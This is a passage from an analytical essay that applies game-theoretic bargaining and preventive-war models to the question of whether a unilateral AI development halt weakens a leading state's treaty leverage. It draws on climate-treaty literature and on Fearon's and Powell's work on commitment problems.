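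Suppose instead that the leader promises to stay halted for as long as the talks continue, while the rival promises nothing. Endless talks are now worth, say, 10 to the leader and 40 to the rival, and the leader's payoff under a treaty falls to 35. The leader could still leave the talks and resume racing with its lead intact, but it would get only 30, so its threat to leave is not credible and has no effect. Nash's formula gives 55 to a leader that can resume at once with its lead intact. Here the leader gets 20 less because it has to leave the talks to resume.

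A leader that can resume racing without leaving the talks is much better off. It might announce a one-month halt and say that, if there is no treaty by then, it will start racing again while continuing to negotiate. The rival should believe this because the leader prefers racing to staying halted. After that month, endless talks would again be worth 30 to the leader and 20 to the rival, so the rival gains very little by waiting and the leader still gets close to 55. This argument fails if the leader fears the race so much that it would not resume.

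A leader that can't resume has fallbacks of 10 and 40 whether it stays or leaves, so it gets 35, no less than a leader that could resume only by leaving. The two leaders get different amounts if the rival gains more from the halt. If endless talks would be worth 10 and 60, the formula gives the leader 25. A leader that could get 30 by leaving and racing would do so rather than accept 25, so the rival has to offer it 30. A leader that can't resume has to accept 25. The ability to resume after leaving therefore protects the leader only against terms worse than racing, and only while its lead lasts. If the rival caught up enough during the halt to reduce the leader's payoff from racing to 20, the leader would have to accept 25 as well.

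A halt's wording may therefore matter as much as its length. If the leader pledges not to train larger models while negotiations continue, the rival has a reason to prolong them. A fixed end date, such as 1 March, avoids this problem, provided that the leader's companies keep their chips, staff and data centres ready.

These examples fix each side's conduct during the talks in advance. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players choose their conduct again after every rejection. A treaty is worth a total of 1 per round to the two players. Their first example fits AI well, though it was not written about AI. In a round without a treaty, each player gets 0.4 if both hold back and nothing if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.6 and the other loses 0.2.

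In one equilibrium, both sides race after every rejection and settle immediately on Rubinstein's shares. With discount factors of 0.9, a leader that proposes first gets 0.526. In another equilibrium, the leader holds back whenever the rival rejects its offer, while the rival races. The rival then offers the leader slightly more to compensate for the 0.2 it lost. Rejecting an offer becomes profitable for the rival, and the leader's share falls to 0.316. The same talks can therefore end very differently depending on what each side expects the other to do after a rejection.

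Compensation is possible in this example because the rival gains 0.6 by racing alone and the leader loses only 0.2. In a second example, a player who races alone gains 0.9 and the other loses 1.1. The rival would gain too little to compensate the leader for holding back, so both would race after any rejection, and the only equilibrium is an immediate deal. If AI gives a state that races alone a large advantage, mostly at the other state's expense, the second example is more realistic. A leader would then have no reason within the model to hold back, and a halt would depend on something the model omits, such as fear of an accident.

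### Why real talks take so long

In Rubinstein's model, the players agree on the first offer, but the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests for six years before settling for a partial one in 1963. One explanation for the delay is that states have fewer deals to choose from than the model assumes. Even limiting the players to dividing a dollar in whole cents is enough to undermine Rubinstein's result. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that any such division can be an equilibrium if both players have the same discount factor and it is above 0.99.

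Fearon's 1998 article takes this to the limit, with only two possible deals. Each state prefers a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, which is known as a war of attrition. Let s be how much more a state gets each year from the deal it prefers, when a deal is worth 1 a year in total. Let c_L and c_R be what a year without a deal costs the leader and the rival, and r the rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

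s/(r(1 + c_L + c_R − s)).

In Fearon's example, s is 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10 percent. The expected delay is one year, and the chance of a deal within that year is about 63 percent. If r is 5 percent, the expected delay doubles to two years. States that care more about the future have more to gain from good terms and lose less by starting a deal a year late.

By the same logic, states should agree faster on a treaty they expect to be brief. A six-month limit on the largest training runs would be easier to settle than a permanent one, because each side would lose less by accepting the other's terms. But if both sides expected the terms of the short limit to carry over into a permanent treaty, they would bargain over them just as hard.

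A halt could lengthen the talks by making the lack of a treaty less painful. If it reduced the danger enough to lower both states' yearly losses in the example from 5 to 2, the expected delay would rise from one year to two and a half. Losing 2 a year for two and a half years is no worse for either state than losing 5 in one year, so a longer delay need not be a failure. If the halt instead raises the leader's own losses, the leader may get worse terms. When each state knows only its own losses, the one that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and is more likely to get the deal it prefers.

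The historical evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give in on farm subsidies. Fearon also quotes a 1955 memo by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who thought that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production and that America's greater military potential was therefore a source of bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". The arms race Dulles wanted to exploit went on for decades. The case for racing ahead in AI to get a better treaty later has the same structure as his argument.

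Fearon acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also delay treaties, and that it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future. States also rarely bargain seriously over deals they expect to be unable to enforce, so the talks historians can study are those in which the terms were the main obstacle. And states can usually invent compromises between two proposals. In most such models, this should bring back an immediate deal if the states know each other's preferences, but otherwise each may still hold out to convince the other that it needs better terms.

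Long delays are possible even with full information and many possible deals. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) models a union that decides in each period whether to strike. In some equilibria, the union strikes for several periods before reaching a deal both sides could have foreseen. Fernandez and Glazer suggest that tariff wars and other wars may have a similar explanation.

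Outside options may shorten such standoffs even when they are too small to affect the terms of a deal. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, had people bargain over a pie that shrank by 10 percent a round. In some sessions, participants knew they might be facing a robot that always demanded 70 percent. Without an outside option, many people imitated the robots in the hope that the other side would give in, and deals took longer. Allowing either player to leave with a third of the pie sharply reduced the imitation and the delay. A third is less than an ordinary bargainer would expect from a deal, but more than the 30 percent the robots offered, so players did better by leaving than by giving in to a robot's demand, which removed the reason to imitate one.

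If a leader could still resume development after a halt, a rival would have less to gain by pretending that its demands were fixed. But people in this experiment left more frequently than the theory predicted, often because they would rather lose money than accept an unequal offer. These departures cancelled out the gains from faster deals. A leader that keeps the ability to resume might therefore have shorter talks, but it would also be more likely to end them without a treaty.

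## What have models of acting before a climate treaty found?

Every country suffers from the world's total emissions, but each pays for its own cuts. Campaigners therefore often urge their government to cut more than its own interest justifies, hoping that others will follow. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, modelled how such a cut affects total emissions, both when countries never agree a treaty and when they negotiate one afterwards.

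### If there is never a treaty

In Hoel's model, a country's payoff is its benefit from the total cut in emissions, minus the cost of its own cut. Each further unit of the total brings less benefit than the last, and each further unit of a country's own cut costs more. A selfish country cuts emissions until one more unit would cost it as much as it gains. One country, the early mover, goes further and acts as if each unit were worth an extra h to it, perhaps because its citizens feel responsible for the climate. The other country remains selfish.

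Suppose each country's payoff is 12X − X²/2 − x²/2, where X is the total cut and x is its own. Cutting one more unit brings a country a benefit of 12 − X at a cost of x, so two selfish countries cut 4 each, for a total of 8. If the early mover cuts 6 instead, the neighbour does best by cutting 3. The total rises to 9 rather than 10, because the neighbour cuts one unit less, offsetting half of the early mover's two extra units.

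The neighbour emits more because the early mover has already prevented the worst of the harm, which makes the neighbour's own cuts less valuable. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model and shows that this increase is always less than the early mover's extra cut. Without a treaty, early restraint therefore reduces total emissions, but by less than the early mover's own cut.

In *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, Sturm and Weimann (2004) tested this with 120 economics students, who played as countries in groups of five for ten rounds. The model predicted that when one country had an extra reason to cut emissions, it would raise its cut from 30 to 40, and the other four would each lower theirs from 47 to 46. Among players who chose at the same time, cuts were fairly close to these predictions, especially in later rounds.

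In other groups, one player chose first and the rest could see the choice. Most of these leaders tried to set an example by cutting at or near the level that was best for the whole group. In three of the 12 groups, everyone cooperated until at least the second-to-last round. In seven, most of the other players took advantage of the leader. Leading did not raise the leaders' profits. With only six groups in each version of the game, few of the differences were statistically significant.

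### If the countries bargain afterwards

An early cut also changes each country's fallback, which is what it would get if later talks failed. In the example, each country's fallback is 56 when both are selfish. When one cuts early, its fallback drops to 49.5 and its neighbour's rises to 63, so the early mover gets worse terms under Nash's formula.

If the countries can pay each other, moving early affects only the payment. They agree on the total cut that is best for them jointly, 9.6 in the example, and then divide the gains. The early mover's payoff under the treaty falls from 57.6 to 50.85, but emissions are the same as if it had waited.

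If they cannot pay each other, the early mover has to compensate its neighbour by cutting more while the neighbour cuts less. The cuts in the treaty change from 4.8 each to about 6.24 for the early mover and 3.51 for the neighbour. The total cut rises from 9.6 to 9.75, so emissions end a little lower.

When the countries differ, an early commitment to cut emissions can leave them higher. Suppose each unit of the total cut is worth 1 to the early mover and 8 to its neighbour, and a cut of x still costs x²/2. Without a treaty, they cut 1 and 8. Nash's solution without payments is a treaty in which they cut 3 and 12, for a total of 15. If the early mover commits itself to cutting 2 even without a treaty, the neighbour's fallback rises from 40 to 48. That is what the neighbour would have got from the original treaty, so it insists on better terms. The new treaty has cuts of about 3.3 and 11.5,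 for a total of 14.8 instead of 15.

When costs rise with the square of the cut and payments are impossible, a small early cut raises total emissions under the treaty exactly if

B′_E / C_E > B′_N / C_N.

Here B′ is a country's benefit from one more unit of the total cut and C is the total cost of its own cut, both measured at the treaty the two would otherwise have signed. E is the early mover and N is the neighbour. In the last example the ratio is 1/4.5 for the early mover and 8/72 for the neighbour, so the early mover's is twice as large. Near the original treaty, the neighbour can then cut two units less for each extra unit the early mover cuts. If the neighbour had acted early instead, emissions would have ended lower.

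Early cuts might lead to a weaker treaty, as Brandt reports, but the examples show that they don't always. Sturm and Weimann summarise Hoel's result as though they do. The early mover still gets worse terms in all of these cases, so the leverage claim holds even where the climate benefits.

### Why states might do less before talks

The same reasoning gives a selfish country a motive to do less than it otherwise would. Even when no treaty is expected, a selfish country that moves first in Sturm and Weimann's game should cut 18 instead of 30, since the others will then cut slightly more. Expecting negotiations adds further motives, because what a country does beforehand can change what each side would get if the talks failed.

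Buchholz and Konrad showed in 1994 that countries may choose worse technology before they negotiate. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) explains that a country that has built a lot of renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to accept a tighter limit, while a country that has built little can get a looser one by arguing that cuts are expensive. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once a country has paid for an investment, its partners can use the negotiation to take part of the return. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewables.

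In Harstad's own model, countries invest and emit repeatedly, and their treaties limit emissions but not investment. Short treaties discourage investment because countries have little time to benefit from it before they bargain again. Countries also expect the next negotiation to reduce the damage from climate change, which makes clean technology seem less urgent. They may invest even less than they would if they expected no treaty, and all of them can end up worse off. This is more likely when there are many countries and when clean technology is expensive and lasts a long time. A longer treaty helps by giving countries more time to benefit from their investments, but it is hard to know what the limits should be decades ahead.

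Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, consider two regions that set their policies now and negotiate later. A lax policy now, such as permitting inefficient buildings, makes later cuts more expensive. To see why a region might want this, rearrange the formula for a side that gets a share θ of the surplus. Its payoff under the treaty is

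(1 − θ) × (its own fallback) + θ × (V − the other region's fallback).

A region with a large θ gains most by lowering the other's fallback. Having many inefficient buildings, for example, means it will pollute heavily if the talks fail, so the other region will concede more to prevent that. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. A region with a small θ cares more about its own fallback. Because it would cut emissions less without a treaty than with one, it prepares for failure by investing less in making cuts cheaper. They call this effort substitution. If each extra ton of emissions does more harm than the last, a region that commits itself to high emissions also makes the other region's cuts more valuable, which induces that region to cut more.

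All three effects raise emissions even after the treaty is signed. Beccherle and Tirole find that these emissions are always higher than if the regions had reached a binding agreement at the start, and can be higher than if they had never negotiated. They suggest that countries that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty should at least limit the pollution permits they issue for future use.

Preparing for a treaty weakens a country's bargaining position in some models but not in all. In Muûls (2008), governments negotiate emission targets and make payments to keep each other in the agreement, and a country has a better bargaining position if its firms have invested in making emission cuts cheaper. Whether preparation helps or hurts a country seems to depend on how countries share the costs of a treaty, including whether those that make the cheap cuts are paid for them.

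### When others learn from an early cut

The models so far assume that everyone knows how harmful emissions are and how much it costs to cut them. If the early mover knows something that the others don't, its cut may change what they believe. Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, assume that each government knows privately whether climate change would do its country high or low damage. The other governments try to infer this from how much it emits before the talks. If they conclude that its damage would be high, the treaty requires deeper cuts from everyone.

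A country can't convince others that its damage from climate change is high just by saying so, because a country with low damage might say the same to get a better deal. An early cut in emissions is convincing only if it is worthwhile for a high-damage country but not for a low-damage one. Suppose either kind of country gains 10 from being believed. If a high-damage country would lose 6 by making the cut and a low-damage country would lose 12, only the high-damage country would make it, so the others should believe it. If the low-damage country would lose only 8, both would make the cut and the others would learn nothing from it. A high-damage country may therefore have to cut much more than it would like, so that a low-damage country would not match it.

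Being believed to have high damage can also hurt the early mover, because its own limit gets tighter along with everyone else's. Brandt and Nannerup can't say in general whether the benefit of other countries' cuts outweighs the burden of the tighter limit. When it doesn't, a country would rather appear to have low damage.

In Brandt's 2003 model, countries have private information about the cost of cutting emissions. If countries' costs are unrelated, each wants to seem to have high costs so that others will cut more. But if costs are similar everywhere, a country that discovers they are low has a reason to prove it with a large early cut, because the others will learn that they can cut cheaply too. Brandt also warns that the country that acts first is likely to be disappointed, since it is the one with the highest hopes for how others will respond. This resembles the winner's curse, in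 which the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the value of the prize.

Private information can also make early action counterproductive. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) describes a model by Konrad and Thum in which two parties each have private knowledge of their own cost of contributing to a shared goal. If one of them commits itself before the talks, they are less likely to reach an agreement.

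Theory alone isn't enough to determine which response is strongest. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, list three ways in which one country's emissions cut raises emissions elsewhere and six in which it lowers them, including the spread of technology, learning from another country's policies, and reciprocity. They think the six may well outweigh the three, but most are hard to measure. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023), in *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, report that countries which put a price on carbon encourage others to do the same. But a carbon price can start low and rise gradually, so adopting one is a much smaller step than halting frontier AI development.

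### How well do these results apply to AI?

Both climate change and an AI catastrophe could harm countries that did little to cause them, but the harms may build up differently. In Hoel's model, one country's emissions cut makes the other's less valuable, whereas one country's restraint on AI might make the other's more valuable. Suppose a leader and a rival are racing, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy both. The total risk is 51 percent. If only the rival stops, the risk falls by 21 points, to 30 percent. If the leader has already stopped, the rival can remove the remaining 30 points by stopping too. Because the leader's restraint makes the rival's more valuable, the free-riding result doesn't carry over to this kind of harm. It still applies to harms that accumulate as more AI is developed, if the first part of a reduction does the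 most good.

The bargaining result holds in either case, because a halt can still raise the rival's fallback. One reason is that a halt gives the rival a better chance of winning the race, whereas a country that cuts emissions does not give its neighbour a military advantage. A halt could therefore shift the terms of a treaty further than an early emissions cut would. If chips or money can't make up for losing the lead, the case without payments applies. The leader would then have to accept tighter limits on its own development and looser limits on the rival's, and the treaty might allow a larger total amount of dangerous work.

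An AI treaty could begin with two states, while a climate treaty needs many. This makes short treaties less likely to be worse than none, as they can be in Harstad's model. Leading by example might also work better between two states. In Sturm and Weimann's experiment, players who followed the leader were exploited by those who didn't. With only two states, no one else can exploit the follower, though the follower can still exploit the leader.

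The motives for doing less before talks arise whenever a negotiation is coming and investments last, so they apply to AI with two states as well as with many. A state that expects a limit on computing power might buy extra chips or rush to finish a large training run, so that a low limit would hurt it more and it could demand a higher one. It might also neglect inspection methods that protect trade secrets, since having them would make inspections harder to refuse. A leader that halts would forgo some of these tactics, but its rival could still use them. An early agreement not to build up computing power before the talks would serve the same purpose as Beccherle and Tirole's proposed limit on future permits.

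Whether a rival speeds up or slows down also depends on what it gets from the leader. In climate policy, a country that cuts emissions develops cleaner methods, which others can copy and use to cut their own. Golombek and Hoel, in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, show that this makes it uncertain whether emissions elsewhere will rise. An AI halt might slow the rival for a different reason, because it would have no newer models to copy. Market effects work in the opposite direction, since when a country burns less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if the leader's companies stopped buying chips for larger training runs, chips would become cheaper and easier to get elsewhere, unless export controls kept them from the rival. Some engineers and customers might also move to the rival's companies. Even if none of this happened,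 the rival might race harder because it had a better chance of winning.

Brandt's condition that costs be similar everywhere has a plausible equivalent in AI. The leader sees the behaviour of the most advanced models first, and if its rival uses similar methods, the rival will probably face any danger the leader discovers. A leader that thought its models were safe would lose a lot by halting, because it would be giving up a race it expected to win. The rival would therefore have some reason to treat a halt as evidence of danger. But it would first have to verify that the halt was real, which is harder than checking a country's emissions, and rule out other explanations such as technical trouble or domestic politics.

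How quickly the leader could resume affects both its bargaining position and the strength of this signal. A wind farm keeps working after climate talks fail, whereas a halt that the leader can quickly reverse barely changes its fallback. Hoel's bargaining result therefore applies much less strongly to such a halt. A short halt is also easy to imitate, because a leader that saw no danger could halt for a month, collect any concessions on offer, and then resume. A longer halt is more convincing because the leader permanently loses some of its lead, but that loss also weakens its position in the talks.

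## How can a coming power shift block a deal both sides want?

The models of Nash, Rubinstein and Hoel predict what two sides will agree on and assume they will keep the agreement. According to the power-shift claim, that assumption can fail when one side is about to become much stronger. In 1995, Fearon built a model of war on this idea and worked out how large a power shift has to be to prevent a deal.

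### Why conflict is a puzzle

Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. They know this before they fight, so why don't they agree on a split and save the $40?

Fearon argues that most explanations of war don't answer this question. A state may have more to gain than to lose by fighting, but a deal could give it the same expected gain without the losses. A deal should exist as long as the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are fighting over. Even if they can't divide it, they need not fight, because they could draw lots for it with the same odds of winning as in a war. But Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the loser of such a lottery could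 still go to war.

Fearon finds two good explanations for why states might fight even when a deal would benefit both. The first is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to exaggerate both. The second is a commitment problem, which can arise even if both states know everything about each other.

### The condition for a single power shift

In Fearon's model of a power shift, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. Each year, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or starts a conflict. Whoever wins the conflict keeps the whole prize forever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor for one year. The rising state's chance of winning a conflict is q₁ this year and q₂ in every later year. A conflict lowers the declining state's total payoff by c.

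If the declining state acts now, it can expect

(1 − q₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will use its new strength next year to demand as much as it can without provoking a conflict. The declining state will then get only what a conflict would give it at that point, which is (1 − q₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising state can try to make up for this by offering a generous share today, but it can't offer more than the whole of this year's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most

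1 + δ[(1 − q₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

Acting now is better than waiting if the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

δq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The right-hand side is small when δ is close to 1, so raising the cost of conflict does little to prevent it. A higher cost makes acting now less attractive, but it also makes waiting less attractive, because the declining state would concede more next year to avoid conflict.

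The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack by the other state. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. The United States had reason to fear the bargaining power Iraq would gain by dominating the oil supply, though it had no reason to expect an Iraqi invasion of America.

Fearon also applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's military power grow and feared what Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise would have been worthless. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

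The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting larger demands, the rising state would gain nothing by making them, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now.

### Racing, halting alone and halting together

To apply the condition to AI, suppose δ is 0.9 and a conflict costs each side 2. The whole prize is then worth 10, and the right-hand side of the condition is 2 × 0.01, or 0.02. The leader starts with a 60 percent chance of winning. The table compares four courses the two states could take.

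| What the states do | Side that gains strength | Chance of prevailing | δq₂ − q₁ | Other side's payoff if it acts now | The most the other side can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader races on | Leader | 0.6, then 0.9 | 0.21 | 2 | 1 |
| Leader halts alone | Rival | 0.4, then 0.7 | 0.23 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Both halt | Neither | Leader stays at 0.6 | −0.06 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Leader advances slowly | Leader | 0.6, then 0.65 | −0.015 | 2 | 2.35 |

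If the leader races on, the rival can expect 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 from acting now. Next year a conflict would cost the rival more than it could hope to win, so the leader could take the whole prize unopposed. Even if the leader gives up all of this year's prize, the rival would get only 1 by waiting, so it acts now.

A lone halt by the leader can reverse the power shift without removing it, because the rival continues and the leader becomes the declining side. Acting now is worth 4 to the leader, while waiting is worth at most 1.9. The leader could act by starting a war or by resuming development before the rival overtakes it, and either would end the halt.

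If both sides halt, neither has to fear what the other will demand next year, because the same range of treaties will still be better for both than a conflict. Those treaties give the leader between 40 and 80 percent of the prize each year. The two sides still have to bargain over the leader's share within that range, and the leverage claim is about how they would do so.

The joint halt also depends on neither side gaining too much by moving first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell argues that a first-strike advantage is also a power shift, since a state that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike first. In his model, if conflict destroys a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, no deal can last when striking first raises a state's chance of winning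 by more than 12.5 percentage points over a simultaneous start. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal, because even in July 1914 European leaders did not think they did. He finds it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of deals and make other problems harder to solve.

Powell adds that peace can be expensive. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", and wondered whether the United States would have to start one at the best available moment. In the example, avoiding a conflict saves the two sides 4 in total, which is worth 0.4 a year. If watching and deterring each other under a joint halt cost them more than 0.4 a year, and a conflict would end that expense, no division of the prize would satisfy both.

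The condition also needs care when conflict would be very damaging. If the leader races on, a rival that would lose more than 3 in a conflict would wait, because acting now would bring it less than the 1 it can get by waiting. Its losses in a full-scale war between two nuclear powers would surely exceed three years' worth of whatever they were competing for. The model therefore applies better to less destructive preventive action, such as sabotaging data centres, though sabotage is also less likely to settle who gets the prize.

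### Why better terms today may not be enough

Suppose the leader acts on the leverage claim and halts alone only after the rival has promised it a permanent 60 percent of the prize. Both want this deal, because the leader would get 6 instead of the 4 it expects from a conflict, and the rival would get 4 instead of 2. But a year later, the rival has a 70 percent chance of prevailing, and a conflict would be worth only 1 to the leader. The rival can now demand 90 percent of the prize every year, and the leader will give in. Since the leader can foresee this, the promise of 60 percent is worth little to it today.

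The leader needs something the rival can't take back. Negotiating for a larger share doesn't help, because a promise of 80 percent would be no more reliable than a promise of 60. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell stresses that deals fail partly because one side can't hand over enough at once. If the leader races on, for example, the rival needs 2 to be willing to wait, but this year's prize provides only 1. The leader could close the gap by borrowing against its future gains and handing over another 1 immediately. It would still keep 8 out of 10, compared with 4 from a conflict. Powell suggests that loans or foreign aid could provide such immediate transfers in practice.

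A rising state could also give up some of the sources of its new strength, as Fearon notes, and an AI treaty might require it to do so.

### Why speed matters more than size

A leader whose chance of prevailing jumps from 60 to 90 percent in one year provokes the rival, but a leader that makes the same gain at five points a year does not. In the first year, the gradual leader must give the rival 65 percent of the prize to keep it from acting. In the next three years it must give 60, 55 and 50 percent. By the fifth year, the leader's chance of prevailing is 80 percent and the rival would gain nothing by fighting, so the leader can keep the whole prize. The rival ends up with nothing, as it would after a sudden jump, but it has already received shares of the prize worth as much to it as a conflict in the first year.

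*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) found the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and rivalry between political parties. A side that is weak now but expects to become strong wants to buy off its opponent, but it can't pay enough in one period, and by the time the remaining payments are due it no longer has a reason to make them. If its strength grows slowly enough, it can pay what it owes in each period and doesn't have to rely on promises.

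In the example, the leader can gain at most about 9 percentage points a year before the rival prefers to act. Renegotiating more often would not raise this limit. If the two states revised their deal every month, each month's shift would be smaller, but so would the share of the prize available to offset it, and the limit would still be between 8 and 9 points a year.

The limit is lower for states that care more about the future. With δ at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the leader could gain only about 4 points in the first year. The rival would lose more by accepting a permanently weaker position, and one year's prize would make up for less of that loss. Krainin (2015) likewise found that relatively slow power shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that war may come only after a delay. For instance, if everyone expects the leader to gain 5 points this year and 30 the next, the rival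 will accept a deal this year and act next year.

### Who sets the terms after the shift?

Fearon's model gives the rising state all the bargaining power. It makes every proposal, so once it is stronger it takes the whole surplus, and this makes waiting look especially bad to the declining state. Powell's 2004 article has a stricter condition that does not depend on who makes the proposals. Let M₁ be the rising state's fallback now, meaning the payoff it could get from a conflict, and M₂ its fallback next year. Let N₁ be the declining state's fallback now, and V the value of the whole prize. No bargaining procedure can prevent conflict if

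δM₂ − M₁ > V − M₁ − N₁.

The right-hand side is the surplus, defined as in Nash's model. The left-hand side is how much the rising state's fallback grows in one period. If that growth is larger than everything the two sides could save by agreeing, they can't reach a deal that both would keep.

In the example, a leader that keeps racing raises its fallback from 4 to 7, so the left-hand side of the condition is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3. This is less than the surplus of 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so the condition doesn't hold and conflict is not inevitable. If the rival could make the proposals next year, it would offer the leader only the 7 the leader would get from a conflict and keep 3 for itself. Waiting would then be worth up to 3.7 to the rival, compared with the 2 it can get by acting now.

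If the two sides instead split next year's surplus equally, as Nash's formula predicts, acting is only slightly better than waiting. A rival facing a racing leader would get 1.9 by waiting and 2 by acting. A leader that had halted alone would get 3.7 by waiting and 4 by acting. Both would still act, but each would wait if its share of the surplus were slightly larger or conflict slightly more damaging. But if each side lost only 1 from conflict, Powell's condition would hold in both cases, and no bargaining procedure could prevent conflict.

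The danger therefore depends partly on whether a state that has become stronger can impose new terms. A leader with much better AI might ignore a limit on its computing power and dare the rival to respond. It would have more trouble taking back money already paid, or running chip factories that depend on the rival's cooperation. The example resembles Fearon's model less when the weaker side controls more of the treaty's benefits.

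When power is stable, Powell's condition never holds, because the two sides' fallbacks can't add up to more than the prize and neither fallback grows. The states might still fail to agree because they misjudge each other or hold out for better terms, but they don't have to fear that a later shift in power will undo the deal.

### Can states foresee a power shift?

Both conditions assume that the two states know what is coming. Nobody knows whether another year of AI development would give the leader a decisive advantage or only somewhat better software. The problem remains under uncertainty, because a state may act on what it expects. Suppose the rival thinks that a year of racing will either raise the leader's chance of prevailing to 90 percent or leave it at 60 percent permanently. In Fearon's version of the example, the rival acts if it puts the chance of the jump above about 44 percent.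 Two governments with different views about AI could therefore disagree about whether there is a danger, and a leader that expected slow progress might not realise how threatening its work looked to the rival.

A related objection is that becoming stronger is often a choice. If everyone can see that racing will provoke the rival, the leader would do better not to race. In the example, it gets 4 from a conflict but could get as much as 8 by staying at 60 percent and bargaining well. The prospect of conflict should therefore deter states from deliberate power shifts that their rivals can see. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who conclude that the classic commitment problem can't explain preventive war without uncertainty. Their main case is the Iraq War of 2003, before which the Bush administration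 wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

Under this objection, the power-shift claim depends on what each side can observe. A leader might race because it expects to hide its progress, and a rival might attack a leader that had really stopped. A halt that the rival can't verify would then give the leader little protection. But the objection assumes that a government can easily stop its own side's progress. When a state grows stronger because its companies are competing with one another, its government may struggle to stop them even if it sees the danger.

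Powell agrees that uncertainty matters but denies that it fully explains war. If states fought only because they didn't know enough about each other, learning more should make peace easier. In 1939, learning more made peace harder. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain of his aims and decided that they could not satisfy him. Civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance, because a quarter of them last more than a decade, and by then each side usually knows the other's strength very well.

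### What if a state is not a single actor?

Fearon treated each state as one rational actor to find out whether such states would ever fight. He accepted that domestic politics is an important cause of war, particularly because leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses.

Powell's 2006 article includes a model in which the power shift happens inside one of the states. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of the prize. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if it accepts a deal, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. Whoever holds office keeps 80 percent of what the state has and gives the rest to the opposition. The government will then accept no less than 71 percent of the prize, but the other state will concede no more than 68 percent, so no deal is possible. If the government were sure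 that its conduct abroad wouldn't affect its hold on office, it would accept 48 percent, and both states would prefer any deal giving it between 48 and 68 percent to fighting. The opposition would be willing to promise to share power in return for peace, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in office.

Deals can therefore be harder to reach when each state is not treated as a single actor, even if the balance of power between the states is stable. A government that expected voters to punish it for "losing" the AI race might reject a treaty that was good for its country. Domestic politics could also make a treaty easier to reach, if voters feared AI more than falling behind.

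### Does conflict settle anything?

In Fearon's model, the winner of a conflict keeps the whole prize forever, but most real wars end less decisively. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended without a total military victory. If two states stop fighting while both could continue, the commitment problem that supposedly caused the war should still be there, so either the fighting solved it or something else caused the war.

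Leventoğlu and Slantchev try to rescue the theory by modelling war as a series of battles in which the states can negotiate before each one. A state that launches a surprise attack gains a temporary advantage, so peace requires each side to believe that the other would respond with a long and costly war. At first neither believes this, because both would want to settle again as soon as possible. As the fighting destroys resources, there is less to gain from continuing, and the threat of a long war can become credible. The states can then make peace, sometimes after losing more than the prize was worth.

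The objection is serious for AI, since many kinds of preventive action would only delay the leader. A cyberattack on the leader's data centres might set back its next model by six months. The rival would then face the same choice again, against a leader that was better defended and had a new reason to hurry. A rival that foresaw this would expect to gain much less from acting than the model assumes. But a delay might be worth having if the rival could use it to catch up, and sabotage is so much cheaper than war that a rival might attempt it for a small gain.

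### How much evidence is there?

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's explanations are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Fearon had anticipated a similar criticism, that states can never make fully binding agreements, so this inability alone can't explain why they fight in one year and not in another. He answered that the size of the power shift and the cost of conflict do vary, and that the model predicts how they affect whether states fight.

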